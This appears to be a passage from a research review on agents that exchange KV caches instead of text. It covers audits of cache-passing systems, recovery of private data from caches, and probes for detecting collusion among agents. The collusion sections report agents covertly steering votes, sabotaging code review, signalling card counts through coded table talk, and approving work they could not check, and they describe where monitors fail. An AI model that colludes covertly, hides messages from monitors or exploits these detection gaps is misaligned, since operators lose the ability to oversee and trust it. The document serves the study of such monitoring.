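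Cheng and colleagues first created a task that the receiver could not solve alone. The sender read four facts, each linking a made-up name to a made-up signal word, such as "invyqqz" and "zevrlel". The receiver saw only a question asking which of the four names went with one of the signal words. The table shows the share of correct answers over 1,500 trials, with Qwen3-8B as the receiver. In the last column, the receiver's prompt included the facts as ordinary text.

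| System | True cache | Mismatched | Irrelevant | Zeroed | Facts as text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LatentMAS | 100% | 11% | 24% | 2% | 100% |
| KVComm | 32% | 23% | 24% | 24% | 99.8% |
| C2C | 23% | 23% | 21% | 6% | 99.8% |

LatentMAS transferred the facts perfectly. With an irrelevant cache, accuracy was 23% to 25% in each of three runs, about what guessing among four names would give. Accuracy was lower than that with a mismatched cache because the receiver relied on the cache's contents. In about 64% of those trials, it gave the answer to the question the cache came from. A payment agent that received the cache for another customer's invoice might likewise pay the wrong account, and the log would contain no text explaining the error.

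KVComm transferred a little information, and C2C transferred none that the test could detect. C2C scored 17 points higher with the true cache than with a zeroed one, but it scored just as high with a mismatched cache. Comparing the true cache only with the zeroed one would therefore have wrongly suggested successful communication. Cheng and colleagues tested one released version of C2C and a KVComm adapted to Qwen3-8B, so other versions might do better.

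The LatentMAS result held for the other four models they tried, though Mistral-Nemo-12B reached only 84% to 86% with the true cache, compared with nearly 100% when it read the facts as text. It also held when they put the facts into short paragraphs. For plain facts like these, the cache was at best about one percentage point more accurate than text.

### The same test on standard benchmarks

On ordinary benchmarks, the receiver sees the whole question and could answer it without help. Cheng and colleagues tested LatentMAS on GSM8K (school mathematics), ARC-Challenge (science questions) and MedQA (medical exam questions). Each row of the table covers five runs of 500 questions.

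| Model | Benchmark | True cache | Mismatched cache | Pairing effect (points) | 90% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | GSM8K | 90.8% | 89.2% | +1.5 | 1.1 to 2.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | ARC-Challenge | 88.3% | 88.1% | +0.2 | −1.2 to 1.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | GSM8K | 93.7% | 93.7% | 0.0 | −1.0 to 1.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | ARC-Challenge | 96.6% | 97.0% | −0.4 | −1.1 to 0.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | MedQA | 75.2% | 74.8% | +0.4 | −1.3 to 2.1 |
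| Qwen3-14B | GSM8K | 93.6% | 94.0% | −0.4 | −1.1 to 0.2 |
| Qwen3-14B | ARC-Challenge | 96.4% | 96.4% | 0.0 | −0.7 to 0.6 |

Before seeing the results, the researchers decided to treat an effect as negligible if they could show it was smaller than 2.8 points in either direction, the size of the gain LatentMAS reported. All seven rows met this criterion. Mistral-Nemo-12B also showed no advantage for the true cache, but its results were too imprecise to meet the criterion.

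The margin is wide enough that an effect just inside it could account for all of LatentMAS's reported gains on these models and benchmarks, which range from −1.6 to +2.3 points. However, most of the confidence intervals are considerably narrower than the margin, and only Qwen3-4B on GSM8K showed a clear benefit from the right cache.

The receiver was not simply ignoring the cache. Random caches reduced accuracy almost to zero, including 0 correct answers out of 2,500 on MedQA. On the same benchmark, zeroing the cache cost 14.7 points, and this loss splits into two parts:

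(true − zeroed) = (true − mismatched) + (mismatched − zeroed)

14.7 = 0.4 + 14.3

Nearly all of the difference is therefore between a zeroed cache and any proper cache, even one about a different patient. A proper cache may help by supplying general cues about the task. A zeroed cache may also do harm, because its empty entries still take a share of the receiver's attention. None of the audit's conditions removes the cache, so the 14.3 points could reflect a benefit from the proper caches, harm from the zeroed one, or both.

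A higher benchmark score doesn't show that one agent passed its reasoning to another, because the score compares a whole system that uses caches with a whole system that uses text. The two systems differ in their prompts, in the amount of text processed and in how the receiver starts its answer. LatentMAS's gain over text could be real and still have little to do with the sender's reasoning about the question. According to Cheng and colleagues, another 2026 study of LatentMAS, by Zhang and Emu, reached a similar conclusion by replacing messages, though with too few runs to rule out small effects.

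A cache could still help the receiver when the pairing effect is zero. All the mismatched caches came from the same benchmark, so the test can't detect help that applies to any question in that benchmark, such as a reminder to work step by step. The result is also weak evidence about harder tasks on which the sender might find something the receiver could not.

### When aligned caches beat text

In *See What I See, Know What I Think*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report much better results for caches. They built an adapter that converts one model's cache for use by another. It strips the sender's position information from the keys, matches layers at similar relative depths, passes each group of keys and values through a separate small network, and adds the receiver's position information. They first trained the adapter to reproduce the cache that the receiver would have computed from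 the same text, then to help the receiver produce good answers.

The tests covered six pairings of Qwen3 models on six benchmarks. When the receiver could not see the question, the adapted cache beat both text and C2C in 33 of the 36 comparisons. On GSM8K, receivers scored 82% to 91% with the adapted cache and 19% to 57% with text.

This agrees with the audit, because a hidden question is private information that the receiver needs. C2C also did badly, as it had with the invented facts, scoring at most 3% on a set of harder mathematics problems. A sender that copied the question word for word into its message would probably have closed most of the gap, so the low scores for text do not show that text cannot carry a question. Chen and colleagues distinguish forwarding the original from generating a summary, which can omit details.

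When both agents saw the question, the adapted cache still beat text on the three benchmarks used in training, by 6 to 22 points on the harder mathematics problems. On the other three benchmarks, the cache won every comparison on OpenBookQA, but text won all six on MMLU-Redux and five of six on MedQA. This pattern suggests that some of the gain comes from training. The adapter was trained for 2,000 steps on the first three kinds of problem, using worked solutions the receiver wrote with the correct answers as a guide. It may have learned to put the receiver in a good state for mathematics whatever the question. Giving the receiver a cache from a different question would test this, but the main comparisons don't include that test.

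Another of their experiments agrees with the audit and shows that a receiver that already has the question needs very little of the cache. They had Qwen3-4B pass caches to a copy of itself and zeroed all but 10 of the cache's 288 groups of keys and values. When the receiver could see the question, its accuracy on GSM8K fell only from 91.7% to 88.3%. Without the question, accuracy stayed low even with 150 groups intact.

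In the last experiment, two agents each read a document before anyone had asked a question, and a third agent then had to answer from both. With an 8-billion-parameter sender and a 4-billion-parameter receiver, adapted caches produced exactly the right answer 56% of the time, compared with 24% for forwarding the complete documents as text and 36% for giving one model all the documents and the question. Both text conditions included every word of the documents, so the caches may have done better because they made the information more usable. The adapter was also trained specifically on this task, which could have taught the receiver the short answer format that exact scoring rewards.

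### Recovering private text from a cache

A cache that carries everything the sender read includes information the receiver should not have. Asif and colleagues gave each agent some private information and trained a decoder to reconstruct it from the caches the agents exchanged. Across several models, benchmarks and arrangements of agents, the decoder recovered the meaning of the original from unprotected caches 76% to 90% of the time, as judged by another model.

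Their defence, LCGuard, changes the cache before the sender passes it on. For the keys K, with a similar formula for the values, the filter is

K′ = K + W₂ σ(W₁ LN(K))

where LN rescales the numbers, σ is a simple nonlinear function, and W₁ and W₂ are trained matrices that squeeze the correction through a quarter as many dimensions as K has. The filter and the decoder train against each other. The decoder tries to lower its reconstruction loss, and the filter tries to lower (task loss − β × reconstruction loss), where a larger β puts more weight on privacy. The table gives the results for a chain of four Qwen3-4B agents on a privacy benchmark.

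| Protection | Private information reconstructed | Benchmark's leak rate | Tasks solved | Helpfulness (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87% | 58% | 72% | 0.78 |
| PrivAct (agents trained to respect privacy in their outputs) | 85% | 18% | 70% | 0.61 |
| ADAPT (noise added to caches) | 33% | 15% | 42% | 0.29 |
| LCGuard | 22% | 20% | 71% | 0.71 |

Inspecting only text can miss information that agents' caches reveal. PrivAct's agents disclosed much less by the benchmark's measure, but the decoder could still reconstruct nearly as much from their caches.

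Across all settings, LCGuard reduced the rate of successful reconstruction to between about 20% and 37%. This protection may not hold against a determined attacker. The filter adds a correction to the cache instead of replacing it, and the correction can affect at most a quarter of the directions in each key or value, so information in the other directions passes through unchanged. In a test with a weaker privacy setting, a larger decoder raised the success rate from 28.5% to 36.5%. The paper also describes the filter as acting on the final layer's keys and values, whereas LatentMAS passes on those from every layer.

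Even the 90% for unprotected caches probably understates the risk, because recovering the sender's input doesn't always require a trained decoder. In the standard attention equations, which Chen and colleagues set out, a value is a fixed linear function of the hidden state that enters the layer. At the first layer, that state is the token's embedding. Anyone with the model's weights could therefore compute the first-layer value for every token in the vocabulary and look for matches in the cache. LatentMAS and KVComm both pass on the first layer, and KVComm's code always includes it.

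### Turning a cache back into text

The same lookup would let an auditor translate much of a cache into text. The auditor could easily check that text by running the model on it, which should reproduce the cache. But the lookup would recover only what the sender read or wrote, so it would miss the steps that a LatentMAS sender takes without producing tokens.

For those steps, an auditor could try giving the cache to a copy of the receiving model and asking it questions in plain language. Qwen3-8B answered all 1,500 questions about the invented facts this way, so a compatible model can retrieve specific facts from a cache. These studies did not test whether such a model can describe a sender's unspoken reasoning. Its description might contain as many false details as the ones natural language autoencoders produce, and the auditor would have no source text to check them against.

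A record of what agents pass each other is easier to keep than to interpret. In the LatentMAS pipeline that Cheng and colleagues audited, the sender's computation involves no randomness, so an operator could save the text each agent received and the exact model version, then rebuild the cache later instead of storing megabytes for every handover.

### Looking for collusion inside several agents

Agents that exchange ordinary text leave a transcript, but the transcript may not reveal what they are doing. Rose, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability*, study secret collusion, in which some agents in a group covertly work towards an outcome that the operator would reject. Their benchmark, NARCBench, has three parts:

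- In Core, a committee of four agents discusses a choice and votes. In half of the runs, some members have instructions to push for the worse option without being noticed, and they can first make plans in a private channel.
- Transfer has different tasks, such as sabotaging a code review or promoting a worthless share.
- In Stego, agents play blackjack. One counts cards and signals the count through innocent-looking table talk, using a code agreed with a partner, who adjusts the bets.

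The monitor sees the agents' activations but not the private channel. Rose and colleagues trained a linear probe on Core to separate colluding agents from honest ones, which gives each agent a score. They then combined the scores in several ways. Peak Suspicion takes the highest score in the group. Deception Split, which assumes two colluders among four agents, is

S = (s₁ + s₂)/2 − (s₃ + s₄)/2

with the scores in descending order. If they are 3.1, 2.9, 0.2 and 0.1, Peak Suspicion is 3.1 and Deception Split is 2.85. Two other detectors train a further classifier, one on summary features of the scores and the other on the agents' activations sorted by score. The fifth, Activation Alignment, ignores the scores and measures how similar the agents' activations are to one another.

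For each of the four open models tested, detection on Core reached an AUROC of 1.00, and the best detector scored 0.99 to 1.00 on Stego without further training. Language models that read only the Stego transcripts could not distinguish the two kinds of game. Even when given examples of colluding agents, Claude Sonnet caught only 11 of 20 colluding runs.

Transfer was harder. With a threshold that allows 1% false alarms, the best detector for Llama-3.1-70B caught only 38% of the colluding runs.

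### Agents who refuse to collude

In NARCBench, every colluding agent had been told to collude and no honest agent had, so a probe could succeed by detecting the instruction. Sinha found the same confusion of exposure with commitment in single agents. Mohsin and Rahman (2026), in *What Do Collusion Probes Read?*, tested for this confusion by adding agents that receive the instruction and refuse it.

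They reused the 50 committee scenarios from Core and ran 2,500 discussions among groups of three to eight Qwen3-14B agents. The refusers got the same instruction and private invitation as the colluders, plus a sentence saying they had decided not to take part. Other agents either had a private channel and an honest purpose or argued openly for the option the colluders wanted.

A probe trained by NARCBench's method could not distinguish colluders from refusers (AUROC 0.46). Mohsin and Rahman also rebuilt AcMAS, a published detector that flags agents whose internal states differ from normal ones. Their version flagged 88% of colluders and 85% of refusers.

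They then trained a better probe by including refusers and the other misleading cases among its honest examples. It separated colluders from refusers perfectly and caught 86% of the attempts before the vote at a 1% false-alarm rate. But when they removed the instruction and the private messages from the context and ran the same public messages through the model again, the probe's AUROC fell from 1.00 to 0.61. The probe had mostly detected the colluders' instructions and the refusers' extra sentence.

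The fall could instead have occurred because the probe had never been given messages without their instructions. It was also smaller in other settings, where the score fell to 0.75 on a code-review task and to between 0.77 and 0.80 with two larger models. Another comparison avoids this problem by leaving the context unchanged and looking at runs where colluders received the instruction but neither made a private deal nor voted for the target. The probe still raised an alarm in 59% of those runs, compared with 90% when the colluders acted.

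Two other features of such tests make probes look better than they are. NARCBench scores Core after the vote, when the outcome is already visible, so a rule that flags any run with a vote for the colluders' option reaches an AUROC of 0.990. That rule cannot be used before the vote. Comparisons with text monitors can also be unfair, because in 57% of the attempts no colluder argued for the target in public before the vote. A classifier given every agent's public position in every round caught only 5% of the attempts at a 1% false alarm rate.

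The same doubt applies to the near-perfect scores for the card-counting game, which Mohsin and Rahman did not test. Unlike the honest players, the counter and the partner have instructions and an agreed code in their contexts. Activation Alignment measures how similar agents' activations are, and this difference in context alone could make the pair's activations less similar to the honest players'.

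A probe that detects the instruction is still useful when the monitor has no access to the agents' prompts, for example after an intruder has altered one. The probe even did better than a simple word-count classifier that had access to the prompts and private messages and caught 49% of the attempts. But an operator who can read the prompts would see the instruction without a probe.

### Evidence of the decision itself

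Mohsin and Rahman also tested whether the activations show the agent's choice. They gave agents the collusion instruction, told them they could choose whether to go along, and trained a decision probe to separate agents that joined from agents that refused. Both groups had the same prompt, so the probe could not separate them by detecting the instruction. The table compares the decision probe's AUROC with that of the probe trained on instructed colluders and refusers.

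| Test | Probe trained on instructed agents | Decision probe |
|---|---|---|
| Colluders or refusers, full context | 1.00 | 0.93 |
| The same, without the instruction and private messages | 0.61 | 0.73 |
| Same prompt, joined or refused | 0.86 | 0.98 |
| Collusive or honest goal trained into the weights | 0.995 | 0.93 |

The 0.98 shows that activations differ between agents that join and agents that refuse. Some of this difference may come from words the agents have already written, because an agent that agrees in the private channel has that agreement in its context. The decision probe's worst false alarms came from agents that coordinated in private for honest reasons, so Mohsin and Rahman conclude that the probe detects private agreement more than covert intent.

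The 0.73 is weaker evidence of a hidden decision than it looks. With the instruction and the private messages removed, the model computed the activations from public text alone, so whatever still separated the groups must have been in that text.

The last row avoids this difficulty because no prompt mentions collusion. Mohsin and Rahman fine-tuned one copy of the model on replies from colluders who had acted, with the instruction removed, and another on replies from agents who had coordinated honestly. In a pilot, the first copy voted for the target 96% of the time and the second never did. The probe trained on instructed agents separated the two copies with an AUROC of 0.995, compared with 0.81 for the better of two text classifiers. This probe still scored 0.97 on messages written before any member of the group had argued for the target, even in private, though the test included only 133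 messages from the colluding copy. The decision probe fell to 0.67 on the same messages, and its margin of error includes chance.

These results suggest that the activations can reveal a goal before the agents mention it. But one copy learned from colluders' replies and the other from honest ones, so the probe might instead detect a difference in style that fine-tuning left in the weights.

An intervention gives some evidence that the model uses what the probe finds. When Mohsin and Rahman erased the probe's direction from the states of colluders as they wrote, collusion succeeded in 26% of runs instead of 41%. Erasing a random direction had no such effect. Adding the direction to refusers never made them collude, so the direction may support an existing plan but isn't enough to create one.

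None of these methods yet detects the decision itself reliably. Trained with extra honest examples, the decision probe caught 45% of attempts at a 1% false-alarm rate, and adding more examples of agents who joined did not help. The probe trained on instructed agents flagged every run with the collusive copy, but at its original threshold it also flagged 21% of runs with the honest copy. An operator would have to recalibrate the threshold for each new setting.

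### Collusion without an instruction

Collusion that nobody asked for may be the most worrying kind. Rose and colleagues looked for it in a task where two agents check each other's work, but a fault keeps them from seeing enough of it to judge. Some agents approved the work anyway, and the researchers counted at least one colluding agent in 229 of 480 rounds. Their five detectors, trained on instructed collusion, scored between 0.49 and 0.73, and three were at chance. The researchers acknowledge that some of these approvals may have been poor judgement rather than collusion, and a probe for collusion should not detect those.

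Mohsin and Rahman tried their own probe on episodes released by the task's designers, and it also scored 0.50. A classifier that only counted words scored 0.89, because the agents discussed the collusion openly in their channel. But Rose and colleagues, who ran the task themselves and checked only the agents' justifications and later reflections, found the collusion stated in only 2 of their 229 cases. The two groups may have been looking at different behaviour or at different parts of the record.
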